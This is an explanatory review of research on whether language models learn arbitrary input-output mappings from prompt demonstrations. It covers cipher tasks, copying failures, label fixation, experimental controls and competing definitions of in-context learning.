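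Guo and colleagues did find a task that newer models often failed. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files between 16 slots, and asked what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. In another 9 cases, Opus ran out of space before it gave an answer. Both models were right all 40 times when the prompt instead listed the final contents of the slots.

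In all 13 of its wrong answers, Opus named something that had been in the slot earlier. This looks like proactive interference, but one mistake in tracing the moves can also lead to an earlier occupant. The final contents aren't listed in the log, so the model can't just look up the latest pair and has to trace a parcel through a long series of moves.

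## Mappings between longer strings

Most of the lists so far paired one word with another, and each word could be treated as a single token. With longer strings, a model has to work out where each string begins and ends, match the whole query instead of one token, and write several tokens in the right order. Longer strings also allow mappings in which each part of the input has its own output, so even a string that isn't in the list can have a correct answer.

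### Two inputs that begin alike

Suppose again that each word is one token ("Messer" means knife and "Stein" means stone):

```
snow owl cat → Gabel Honig Lampe
snow owl kettle → Gabel Treppe Wolke
dog nettle cat → Haus Messer Stein
snow owl kettle →
```

The right answer is "Gabel Treppe Wolke". Two inputs begin with "snow owl", so matching only those words leaves two possible lines. Matching only the last word would work for this query but not for "snow owl cat", because another input also ends in "cat". To be reliable, the model has to combine all three words before it starts to answer.

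Another ambiguity arises after the first word of the answer. Both candidate outputs begin with "Gabel", so an induction head that matches on "Gabel" could copy "Honig" from one line or "Treppe" from the other. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary text, where "San" and "New" can each have many continuations within one text. Switching off the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on that paper's artificial sequences. The heads therefore contribute, even though matching a single token can't determine which continuation is right.

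How much of this confusion a tester notices depends on the scoring. Imagine a model that reads only "snow owl" and picks one of the two matching lines at random. It would get these average scores on the query above:

| Scoring method | Score |
|---|---|
| First token only | 100% |
| Average over the three tokens, with the correct text supplied before each | 83% |
| Average over the three tokens, using the model's own text | 67% |
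| Whole string | 50% |

The first token is always "Gabel", so it doesn't show which line the model chose. Supplying the correct text also hides some errors, because once the tester has supplied "Gabel Treppe", the model can copy the "Wolke" that followed "Treppe" without using the query again. Only the whole-string score shows that the model picks the wrong line half the time.

If every output begins with a different token, the first token identifies the line. The first-token score then measures whether the model found the right line, and the whole-string score measures whether it both found the line and copied the output correctly. When first tokens are drawn at random from a large pool, usually few or none of the outputs share one. Twenty outputs form 190 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with the same first token is 0.19 for a pool of 1,000 tokens, but 19 if every output begins with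 a random digit.

### Copying in order

A model that finds the right line may still copy it incorrectly. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro a single string and asked for an exact copy. Some strings used only two symbols, and others were lists of numbers that the model had to write as a Python list. The strings fitted easily into the models' context windows, but all three models failed on a substantial share of them. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

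The researchers chose strings with many repeated parts. In one test, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied the string correctly less often when more blocks were left unchanged. Such a string contains less information than a fully random one, so the amount of information doesn't explain the failures.

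Wen and colleagues describe two ways a model can copy a string. It can keep track of its position and fetch the 57th symbol when it is about to write the 57th. Or it can find the last few symbols it wrote in the original and copy what came next, as an induction head does. This second method goes wrong when those symbols occur in several places. Keeping track of position is hard because the distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string. In small transformers they trained, the attention patterns showed a mixture of both methods.

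They also proved that a one-layer transformer with any of the usual position encodings can't copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet, while two layers are enough in principle. They then gave each token a row and a column, so that the copy sits directly under the original. A one-layer model with this change, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, copied strings more than a thousand times longer without error.

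This makes the choice of strings important for arbitrary mappings. Random identifiers rarely repeat several tokens in a row, so copying them should cause little trouble of this kind, but strings of 0s and 1s repeat constantly. Some tokenizers also merge several digits into one token, which blurs the boundaries between symbols. For models with such tokenizers, Wen and colleagues used "000" and "111" as the two symbols.

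### Whole strings and separate tokens

With several tokens on each side, the same prompt can come from two kinds of mapping:

```
snow owl → Gabel Honig
dog cat → Treppe Wolke
```

If the tester drew a random output for each whole input, "snow cat" has no right answer. If the tester gave each word its own output, so that "snow" always becomes "Gabel" and "cat" always becomes "Wolke", the answer is "Gabel Wolke". The two lines don't show which mapping the tester used. A third line, such as "snow dog → Gabel Treppe", would be strong evidence for the word-by-word version.

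A model can only look up a whole-string mapping, but a token-by-token mapping requires it to generalise when the query combines tokens in a new way, even though the individual pairs are arbitrary. A token-by-token mapping also takes far fewer bits to specify. A cipher that replaces each of the 26 letters with another is one of about 4 × 10²⁶ possibilities, so it takes 88 bits to specify, and it applies to strings of any length. Assigning a random three-letter output to each of the 17,576 three-letter strings takes about 248,000 bits and covers only strings of that length.

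*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) proposes ciphers of this kind as a test. The prompt contains encrypted words with their solutions, and the model has to decode a new word. One cipher always replaces a given letter with the same letter. The other, the Vigenère cipher, replaces a letter differently depending on its position, so the model can't rely on a single table of letters.

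*Rashid* (2026) uses a letter cipher to turn real languages into apparently new ones. In its test, language models could not undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions. This suits the paper's purpose of making models learn the "new" language from the materials in the prompt. Part of the difficulty may be that models process tokens instead of letters, and an enciphered word splits into unfamiliar tokens.

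### Lining up inputs and outputs

In a simple cipher, the first output symbol belongs to the first input symbol, the second to the second, and so on. Agarwal and Sarawagi (2025), in *The Missing Alignment Link of In-context Learning on Sequences*, tested what happens when a model has to discover the alignment for itself. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, reuse the task and give this example:

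```
ACB: rijjpr
CAB: jjriwp
ABC: rtprjh
BCA:
```

Each capital letter produces a block of two lowercase letters, so the outputs split into "ri jj pr", "jj ri wp" and "rt pr jh". "A" produces "ri", "ri" and "rt"; "C" produces "jj", "jj" and "jh"; and "B" produces "pr", "wp" and "pr". The blocks vary because each capital has a small random generator, called a probabilistic automaton, instead of one fixed output. Both "prjjri" and "wpjhrt" would therefore be acceptable outputs for "BCA".

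The blocks in this example follow the order of the capitals. The task also allows a hidden reordering, the same for every pair. If this reordering reversed the blocks, the output for "ACB" would begin with the block for "B". Two capitals can be ordered in 2 ways, three in 6 and six in 720, so a model has many more alignments to rule out when the inputs are longer. In the original experiments, each prompt had its own generators, so a model couldn't have stored them in its weights.

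Agarwal and Sarawagi found that, except with very short inputs, models didn't learn the mapping consistently at every output position. Scoring only the first token could miss this failure. They attribute it to models not matching each part of the input to the right part of the output, and report that this leaves the induction heads incomplete. This explanation is plausible because a head that always copies from a fixed distance ahead will sometimes copy from the wrong block. In "owl → Treppe", the output comes right after the input and its arrow. In "ACB: rijjpr", the block for "C" begins four letters after the "C", while in "CAB: jjriwp" it begins three letters after.

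The proposed remedy, ICA-Tune, trains the model further on prompts that contain examples. The training data doesn't mark which parts of the strings belong together, but the alignment still appeared in the model's middle layers, and the induction heads in higher layers then abruptly became more complete. ICA-Tune needed fewer training examples than standard fine-tuning and worked better on inputs unlike those in training. The original failure was therefore not a fixed limit of the architecture. But ICA-Tune changes the weights, so the improved scores don't show that the untuned models could have learned the alignment from a prompt.

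Malu and colleagues show, using translation, that training on prompts with examples can also teach a model to use examples badly. A model trained with random examples learned to ignore even a very useful one. When the training examples were always similar to the query, the model became more likely to copy an entire output. In one case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report. It replied with the Tamil translation of another sentence in the prompt, about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. The two English sentences shared only the word "Iraq", so the model had treated translation as a whole-string lookup even though the match was very poor. Mixing similar and unrelated examples in training reduced this copying.

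They measured the tendency with a test that is close to an arbitrary mapping. They put a paraphrase of the query among the demonstrations, then shuffled the translations so that every sentence had the wrong one. A model that follows the pairing should give the translation attached to the paraphrase, even though it is wrong. Models trained only on similar examples were more likely to reproduce one of the other translations, which shows that they copied without properly matching the input.

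Partial credit can make such copying look like learning. On the task with capital letters, Malu and colleagues scored how much of each block the right generator could have produced. A baseline model did better than one trained with random examples, apparently by copying the output of a demonstration that had some of the same letters in the same places. The baseline would have scored much lower under whole-string scoring.

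### Reversible and irreversible ciphers

Fang and colleagues avoided the alignment problem by asking for a short answer instead of a decoded string. The consistent version of their token cipher is reversible because no two tokens share a substitute. The comparison version replaces the same set of tokens but picks a new random substitute for each occurrence, which makes it irreversible.

The main comparison covers four open models. Two of the datasets, SST-2 (film reviews) and Amazon (product reviews), ask whether a review is positive or negative. HellaSwag asks for the best of four continuations of a text, and WinoGrande asks which of two things a pronoun refers to. These are the accuracies with 20 demonstrations, with the irreversible cipher first and the reversible one second:

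| Dataset and share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 50% | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon, 60% | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag, 30% | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande, 10% | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

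The reversible cipher gave better results in 13 of the 16 comparisons. On the reviews, the gap was between 3 and 7.6 points for every model. On the other two datasets, the gap was mostly small, and some models scored close to chance under both ciphers. Fang and colleagues mark OLMo's gain of 0.2 points on HellaSwag as statistically significant, but both of OLMo's scores were only about a point above the 25% expected from guessing.

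On Amazon reviews, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 with 50, and averaged 7.1 over six prompt sizes. It was largest when the cipher replaced between 40% and 60% of the vocabulary. With very few replacements there is little to decode, and with too many the model can hardly understand the text.

The other two of the six models were Llama 3.1 70B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Both scored higher than the plain 8B model under both ciphers, but their gaps were about the same size as the plain model's. Whatever the gap measures, it didn't grow with model size here, unlike the ability to use swapped or meaningless labels.

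### What the gap measures

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the unreplaced tokens help a model equally in both versions. But the irreversible cipher destroys information in the text as well as removing a mapping that the model could learn.

If a review uses "dull" three times, the reversible cipher replaces it with "window" each time, so a reader can still see that one word matters to the writer. The irreversible cipher might replace it with "window", "river" and "spoon". It also turns common words such as "very" into many different tokens throughout the prompt, which makes the text more disorderly. A model might do worse on such text even if it had learned nothing from the consistent version.

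The effect of adding demonstrations suggests that disorder isn't the whole explanation. Going from 5 to 50 demonstrations on the Amazon reviews raised Llama's accuracy by 14.8 points under the reversible cipher and 9.4 under the irreversible one, so the extra disorderly text didn't hurt the model overall. A stricter control would give every review its own reversible cipher. Each review would keep its repeated words, but what the model learned about one review's cipher wouldn't help it with the next. The difference in accuracy between that control and a single shared cipher would measure learning across demonstrations more directly.

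Even a perfect control wouldn't show that a model had decoded anything, because on reviews it could simply link "window" with "negative". Fang and colleagues accept that a model may need only a word's sentiment. This shortcut is much less useful on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the correct option's label is only weakly related to any particular word. The gaps on those datasets are mostly small, which fits this explanation, but Qwen gained 9.5 points on HellaSwag.

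Fang and colleagues used the logit lens (nostalgebraist, 2020) to look for decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B. This technique treats the model's state at a middle layer as if it were the final one and uses it to rank possible next tokens. They replaced 30 common words in Amazon reviews and compared the ranks of the original word and its substitute at the position just before each replacement. Under the reversible cipher, the model's deeper layers at first ranked the original word higher, then ranked the substitute higher as it appeared more often. There was no trend under the irreversible cipher. The researchers call the evidence promising but weak.

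Repetition offers a simpler explanation. After the replacement, the substitute appears repeatedly in the prompt while the original word never does, and language models tend to assign higher probability to tokens that appeared recently. Under the irreversible cipher, no substitute repeats nearly as often. A better test of decoding would be whether "apple" rises in the ranking more where "school" used to be than where the cipher replaced other words.

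### Strings that follow a rule

A cipher relies on an arbitrary table, even if the model must apply it to new text. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses no table and tests whether models can infer a rule that changes one string into another. In one example, the strings contain only the letters "a" and "b", and "b" becomes "a" whenever it comes straight after "ba". Of the 14 possible strings of one to three letters, the rule changes only "bab", which becomes "baa". A model that had found the rule would also change "abab" to "abaa", which it could not look up if it had only memorised those 14 pairs.

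All the rules depend on a short stretch of neighbouring letters. Some use the letters in the input and others use letters already changed in the output, which can lead to different results. For "babab", the rule above gives "baaaa" if it uses the input, but "baaab" if it uses the output so far, because the last "b" then comes after "aa".

Hua and colleagues chose these rules because a known algorithm can always recover them from a reasonably small set of pairs. They put such a set in each prompt and told the model which type of rule to look for, how many letters the rule could depend on and which letters the strings used. The model then had to write the shortest list of rules that explained the pairs. These are the results for rules that depend on the input, with four letters, stretches of up to four letters and three rules to find:

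| Model | Correct rules found | Share of proposed rules that were correct | Tasks in which the rules reproduced every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 37% | 22% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 60% | 10% |

Each setting had ten tasks, so o3-mini's 10% is a single success. The two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, were much better than the others at finding individual rules, but one missing or wrong rule made the whole set incorrect. The models did better in easier settings, particularly when the rules depended on shorter stretches of letters.

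Hua and colleagues point out that a model could reproduce every pair by writing a separate rule for each one, although few of those rules would count as correct. Such a list is a failure to generalise in this test, but it would be the best possible answer for an arbitrary mapping, because random pairs have no shorter description. The two tests can therefore reward opposite behaviour on prompts that look similar.

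Adding more pairs than the algorithm needs made the models' rules less likely to fit the data, even though the original pairs were still there. An ideal learner would have done no worse with the extra pairs. But in a list of random pairs, each new pair is one more thing to remember, so some decline is expected even from a learner that uses the prompt well.

The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The task also required stating the rules, which is harder than using them. A model might convert "abab" correctly by noticing that it ends like "bab", without being able to state the rule.

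## What a score does and does not show

Suppose a model sees the list of 20 English words paired with random German nouns and answers 19 of 20 queries correctly. It seems obvious that the model learned the pairs from the prompt, but that conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Pairs stored in the weights can't help, because the tester drew new ones.
2. No other shortcut beats the stated chance level.
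3. A score well above chance therefore means that the model read the query's own pair and used it.
4. Reading a pair and using it is learning from demonstrations.

Different objections to these tests apply to different premises. If a model just repeats the output it saw most often, the claim that the tests rule out shortcuts is false, but this doesn't affect the definition of learning.

The claim about stored pairs is the easiest to support. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps stored facts from affecting its scores by using the benchmark that Chen, Lin and colleagues introduced in *ICLEval* (2024), which replaces names and facts with random strings of letters and digits. Random strings only prevent recall while they are new, and later models could have trained on the benchmark's fixed set of 2,040 published examples. Some of its tasks, such as reversing a list of words, also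 use operations that a model may already know. Drawing a new mapping for each prompt removes the risk that a model has seen the answers, and it takes almost no extra work.

### Answering from the labels in the prompt

Ruling out every shortcut that beats chance is harder. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) showed how strongly the labels in a prompt can determine the answer, whatever the query. Each prompt in the main experiment had eight short descriptions with one-word labels, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". When Liu labelled all eight "cat" and then gave a description of a dog, six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, and four of them never did.

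The 12% figure needs careful interpretation because Liu scored only descriptions of dogs. A model that always answered "cat" would score 0% on these but 100% on descriptions of cats. Three of the models also scored only 51% to 56% with balanced labels, barely above chance. The clearest result is for Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% with balanced labels to 0% with identical ones. Liu also tested three of the models on sentiment, temperature and size, and their accuracy collapsed in the same way. With four animals to choose from, accuracy fell from 78–92% to zero.

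A label's position mattered as well as its frequency. One correct demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, even though the other seven had the misleading label. The same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. This may be why Qwen3-8B averaged 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", as its answer could have depended on how late the "dog" came.

Liu then replaced the labels with five meaningless words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", spread across the eight demonstrations. Four models gave these five words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. When all eight demonstrations had the same meaningless word, the models repeated it with a probability above 92%. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels it has seen as a complete list of possible answers.

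Other figures in the paper count against such a strong conclusion. In the test with four animals, the models gave the right word a probability of at most 0.2% when the prompt had no demonstrations, but that word was still more probable than the other three animals at least 80% of the time. "Dog" is one of thousands of words that could follow a description, so its low probability after nonsense labels doesn't show that the labels suppressed it. The labels in the demonstrations aren't an exhaustive list of possible outputs either. When the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" a probability of 34.5%, and Qwen3-8B gave it 40.9%.

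The weaker conclusion, that labels in the prompt become much more likely as answers, is well supported, and it affects how to interpret scores on arbitrary mappings. A model that picks from the 20 nouns in the prompt without matching them to inputs scores 5%. With fewer outputs, a model can score much higher without matching them to inputs. If a tester draws outputs for eight pairs from a pool of two, one output will usually be more common than the other. A model that always gives the more common one will score 63.7% on average, although the tester may report chance as 50%.

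### Whether this refutes Bayesian accounts

Liu argues that the result with varied nonsense labels is inconsistent with the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which a model infers a hidden task from the prompt. Liu reasons that five unrelated nonsense words fit no coherent concept, so a Bayesian learner should find them uninformative and go back to "dog". However, Liu concedes that identical labels are strong evidence for a task whose answer never changes.

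A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that evidence can be. Suppose that four of eight inputs labelled "cat" really describe dogs, and that ordinary classification gives the expected label 90% of the time. The probability of seeing these labels is then:

0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.000066

If the task is always to answer "cat", the probability is 1, about 15,000 times as high. A learner that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a constant answer would end with odds of about 15 to 1 in favour, and would answer "cat" for the next dog. The theory therefore predicts the collapse with identical labels.

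The same reasoning applies to varied labels, because a task doesn't have to be sensible to explain a prompt well. Suppose ordinary classification produces any given nonsense word 0.1% of the time, and a task with five arbitrary labels produces each of them 20% of the time. Every demonstration then favours the arbitrary-label task by 200 to 1, and a Bayesian learner should expect another nonsense word. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* describes the possible concepts as ones the model learned in pretraining, which could include arbitrary labels because ordinary text contains plenty of codes and catalogue numbers. The result counts only against versions of the theory in which every possible task has meaningful answers.

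Liu's second argument is based on the model's internal layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed layers 9 to 11 favouring the right animal nearly 100% of the time, even with misleading labels. By layer 14, that rate had dropped to zero. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would work out the right answer and then discard it. But the Bayesian theory describes the probabilities a model ends up with, not the order in which its layers compute them. A model could identify the animal first and take account of the labels afterwards. The layer results show where the change happens, but not whether it is inference or copying.

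### Matching controls to shortcuts

A tester can design the prompts to remove most shortcuts, for example by rotating the outputs. For a list of 20 pairs with 20 different outputs, the tester makes 20 versions, moving every output to the next input each time. The words stay the same, but each output is the right answer to a given query in exactly one version. A model that gives the same output in every version will average exactly 5%.

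Rotation also gives direct evidence that a model used the query's pair. If the pairing is the only thing that changes in the prompt, and the answer changes whenever it does, the model must be using the pairing. The simplest version of this control is Gao and Gao's swap of "foo" and "bar".

The order of the pairs needs a separate control. If the query always belongs to the last pair, a model can score 100% by repeating the last output, and rotation won't reveal this. Regular patterns can also distort the score. In Pythia models with at least a billion weights, Liu found that strictly alternating "cat" and "dog" labels lowered accuracy by 72 to 81 points compared with a shuffled order. To avoid both problems, experimenters can shuffle the pairs and query every position equally often.

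A tester can also measure how a model scores without the evidence it needs by removing the query's pair from the list. The correct output has to stay in the prompt, paired with another input, so that the model can still guess it from the answer set. If the model scores higher than it would by guessing at random from that set, there is a clue the tester has missed.

Sahin and colleagues used a related control on ordinary few-shot tasks. They left out any demonstration with the same answer as the query, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating an answer from the prompt. On three tasks with whole sentences as inputs, a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of its apparent success had depended on having the answer in the prompt.

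| Possible distortion | Control |
|---|---|
| The model guesses among the outputs it has seen | Calculate chance over the answer set as well as the whole pool |
| The model prefers a common or familiar output | Use every output equally often and rotate the outputs across inputs |
| The model prefers recent outputs or continues a pattern | Shuffle the pairs and query every position equally often |
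| The model saw the mapping in training | Draw a new mapping for each prompt |
| The prompt contains an unknown clue | Run the test without the query's pair but keep its output |
| The model handles common tokens better than rare ones | Match token frequency between the conditions |

Differences in token frequency distort comparisons rather than raising the score above chance. If one list uses common words and another uses rare fragments, their scores may differ because models copy common tokens more reliably, as Niu and colleagues found.

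Correcting the scores afterwards is less dependable than designing the prompts well. Liu tried contextual calibration, which measures a model's preference for each label on an empty query such as "N/A" and then adjusts for it. With Pythia-1B, this raised accuracy from zero to 100% on an arithmetic test and from zero to 60% on a test about cats and dogs, but it didn't help on a test of negation.

### Why a low score is hard to interpret

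Even when all four premises hold, they support a conclusion only when a model succeeds. A model may find the right pair and still fail for another reason.

In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, for example, a passage mentions an identifier such as "521351caba13f591", the prompt later stops after "521351ca", and the model has to supply the second half. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, was right 89% of the time, and LLaMA3-70B only 64%. But when the task was to look up a key in a dictionary and copy the text paired with it, LLaMA3-70B scored 91% and TinyLlama 46%.

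Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results on identifiers mainly to the tokenizer. A tokenizer that merges several characters may split half an identifier differently from how it splits the same characters in the whole identifier, which could keep the model from recognizing the match. A tester who saw only the 64% result might wrongly conclude that the larger model was bad at copying.

Accuracy on the dictionary task fell when many keys were similar. An accuracy score counts all errors the same, though they may have different causes. Some wrong answers were values belonging to other keys, which suggests that the model chose the wrong pair. Others were strings that appeared nowhere in the dictionary, which could come from a failure to find any pair or from an error in writing the answer.

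Models can also lose points for the form of an answer. Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, scored form and content separately for six models that accept audio. The tasks included transcribing speech and identifying a speaker's emotion, with format requirements such as writing the answer in capitals. Adding one demonstration to the written instructions raised Phi-4-Multimodal's rate of correctly formatted answers from 60% to 99%. But demonstrations hardly changed how well the models did the tasks themselves.

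Piao and colleagues then removed the written rule about format, so that only the demonstrations showed it. Given several demonstrations, DeSTA2.5-Audio followed the format 99% of the time with the rule but only 71% of the time without it. On a test that required an exact match, that drop would look like a failure to understand the audio. They also found that models that followed written instructions well did not always infer the format from examples.

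A poor score from a chat model may also depend on whether the tester included the special markers that developers train these models to expect around each message. Liu tested two instruction-tuned models with identical misleading labels. Without the markers, accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced labels. With them, the gap shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with the misleading labels than with the balanced ones, which Liu can't fully explain.

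Even a base model may not treat a list as a lookup table. Some of the heads that Gao and Gao studied read labels mainly after a label has repeated, and a list of random outputs may contain no repeats. It is sensible to test one or two pairs in the same layout before testing 200, because a model that fails on the short list is failing for some reason other than length.

### Whether retrieval counts as learning

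A model that passes all these controls has read and used the pair. Whether that counts as learning depends on how learning is defined, and researchers have proposed very different definitions.

Min and colleagues distinguished a strict sense of learning from a broad one when discussing their results with random labels. In the strict sense, learning means capturing the relationship between inputs and labels in the demonstrations. They concluded that their models didn't learn new tasks in this sense, because the models could ignore the relationship and still do well. In the broad sense, learning includes adapting to the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, which their models did.

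Retrieving an arbitrary pair meets the strict definition of in-context learning, which doesn't require the model to do anything with a new input. By that definition, retrieving pairs from a plain list is better evidence of learning than a high score on a familiar task.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, go much further. They count any use of earlier context to improve later predictions, provided that the model acquired this ability from training on many sequences. Their condition for a task that can produce in-context learning compares two ideal predictors:

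expected loss with the earlier context < expected loss without it

The list of 20 pairs, with 1,000 possible outputs, easily meets this condition because it can reduce the loss on each answer from about 10 bits to zero.

Lampinen and colleagues' simplest example of in-context learning is a memory task in which a model receives a piece of information and has to reproduce it after a delay. They admit that this hardly seems to count as learning, but they include it because a trained model can store and reproduce patterns that it never saw in training. Their definition also covers making a verb agree with a subject earlier in the sentence, and they acknowledge that such a broad definition may seem to make the term empty.

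They ask how far the learning generalises, and divide this into three questions: whether the model can learn something new, whether it can learn the same thing from different kinds of presentation, such as examples or instructions, and whether it can apply what it has learned flexibly. A standard repeated-pair test answers only the first, because it always presents the pairs in the same way and asks for the output that goes with an input. A tester could examine flexibility by asking in reverse which English word goes with "Treppe", or by describing the pairs in a paragraph instead of a list.

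De Wynter starts from a stricter tradition, the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this theory, a learner sees examples of a task and must then make few errors on further examples, with high probability:

P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the share of errors allowed and δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. De Wynter's version requires this error limit to hold even if new examples come from a different distribution than the old ones. For instance, a learner trained on short strings should still do well if long strings become more common.

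PAC theory doesn't specify how a learner reaches its answers, so in-context learning can qualify as learning even though the language model's weights stay fixed. The model together with its demonstrations can be treated as the learner, and a query as a new example. But this formal argument only establishes that it makes sense to ask whether a model learns in context. De Wynter leaves it to experiments to show whether a particular model keeps its errors low enough.

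For an arbitrary mapping, the answer depends on which inputs the definition covers. If it covers only the 20 words in the list, perfect retrieval meets the requirement, however often each word comes up. If it covers 1,000 words and the prompt shows 20, even a perfect learner can expect to get only this share right:

20/1,000 + 980/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 2.1%

No learner could do better, so this shouldn't count as a defect in the model. An arbitrary mapping can't test generalisation, which is what de Wynter means by learning.

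Some theories of learning also require the learner to store knowledge and retrieve it much later. De Wynter sets these aside because the model retains nothing from in-context learning once the prompt is gone. Anyone who considers retention essential will deny that using a pair is learning, whatever the score. That disagreement is about the meaning of "learning", and both sides can accept that the model retrieved "Treppe" from the prompt.

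### Rules in unfamiliar symbols

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations and 1.89 million predictions per model. Most of the inputs were strings of symbols. One task was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s had an even number of zeros, and another was to decide whether a longer string contained "abcabb". Other tasks used mazes, graphs and the balance of a vending machine. The queries were generally new, so the models had to apply a rule rather than recall a stored pair.

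De Wynter also replaced the written instructions with random words, leaving the demonstrations intact. These are some of the best average scores across models, with 50% expected from guessing on every task except the last:

| Task | Ordinary prompts | Random words as instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string | 94% | 92% |
| Decide whether the number of zeros is even | 80% | 80% |
| Check the missing part of a maze path | 77% | 74% |
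| Check that a path visits every point of a graph once | 89% | 68% |
| Check that one string is another reversed | 61% | 51% |
| Calculate a vending machine's final balance | 16% | 8% |

On the first three tasks, the demonstrations were nearly as useful with nonsensical instructions as with ordinary ones, which is good evidence that the models could work out the task from the examples. They needed many examples, though, and mostly did best on the random-word prompts with 50 or 100. On the reversal task, the models never scored above chance with these prompts, so the claim that instructions cease to matter holds for only some tasks.

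Part of the improvement with more demonstrations came from more answers fitting the required format. De Wynter counted answers that didn't fit it as wrong. Prompts with two demonstrations and no instructions averaged 9% on the maze task in the table, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With 100 demonstrations, the same kind of prompt averaged 77%. Across all tasks, leaving out the badly formatted answers raised the average for prompts without instructions from 43% to 53%, and the average for chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out its steps, from 46% to 56%.

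The tests with shifted data come closest to the requirement in the formal definition. De Wynter made five sets of queries, each less like the demonstrations than the one before. For "abcabb", the average string grew from 40 characters to 179. Accuracy fell with every ordinary kind of prompt, and it fell more than three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts as with demonstrations alone. De Wynter concludes that the models rely on regularities in the examples and that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

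This is a reasonable interpretation, but longer strings also make a known rule harder to apply. A person who understands what "reversed" means will make more mistakes with 500 symbols than with 80. Separating errors in inferring the rule from errors in applying it would require a comparison with prompts that state the rule and use the same long strings. Accuracy also fell on the prompts that described the task, which suggests that applying the rule was part of the difficulty.

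Conventional machine-learning programs beat the language models' best average on several tasks, including 95% against 80% on deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros. But the programs trained on 2,000 examples, and the language models saw at most 100. The comparison shows that these tasks are learnable, but not that the programs learn more from the same number of examples. The scores are also a poor guide to current systems, because the language models date from 2023 and 2024 and de Wynter left out reasoning models.

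De Wynter gave GPT-4o demonstrations that all had the same label. With a description of the task, it averaged 63%, about the same as with mixed labels and clearly above the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same answer. With demonstrations alone, it averaged 48%, which it could have scored by repeating one label. Instructions may prevent the collapse that Liu observed, although GPT-4o also differs from Liu's models in size and training.

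### Whether lookup predicts success with rules

If models that are good at retrieving pairs were also good at inferring rules, a repeated-pair test could be useful evidence of both. Chen and colleagues published scores for 19 open models on dictionary lookup and on rule tasks such as working out how one list of numbers becomes another. These are five of them:

| Model | Dictionary lookup | Rules for lists of numbers |
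|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 70% | 43% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 87% | 63% |
| LLaMA-30B | 33% | 53% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 43% | 58% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 91% | 66% |

Across all 19 models, lookup and rule scores have a correlation of 0.65. This falls to 0.26 without LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA3-70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which were much better than the rest at lookup. Larger models were usually better at rules, but size had little to do with lookup scores. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and we couldn't learn much about newer models' other abilities from a benchmark on which most of them scored near 100% at lookup.

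A correlation also can't show whether rule learning depends on lookup. To investigate this, Sahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion weights on the same text. For one of them, they ignored prediction errors wherever the model could have found the next token by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same two tokens. This removed much of the reward for learning to copy. After training, that model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

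A model that was poor at retrieving random strings did almost as well as an ordinary model on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals or changing the form of a word. It averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no demonstration in the prompt had the same answer as the query, it scored higher than the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. So a model can be poor at retrieving random strings without being much worse at these tasks. Many of them rely on stored facts, however, so the result is weaker evidence about learning a completely new rule.

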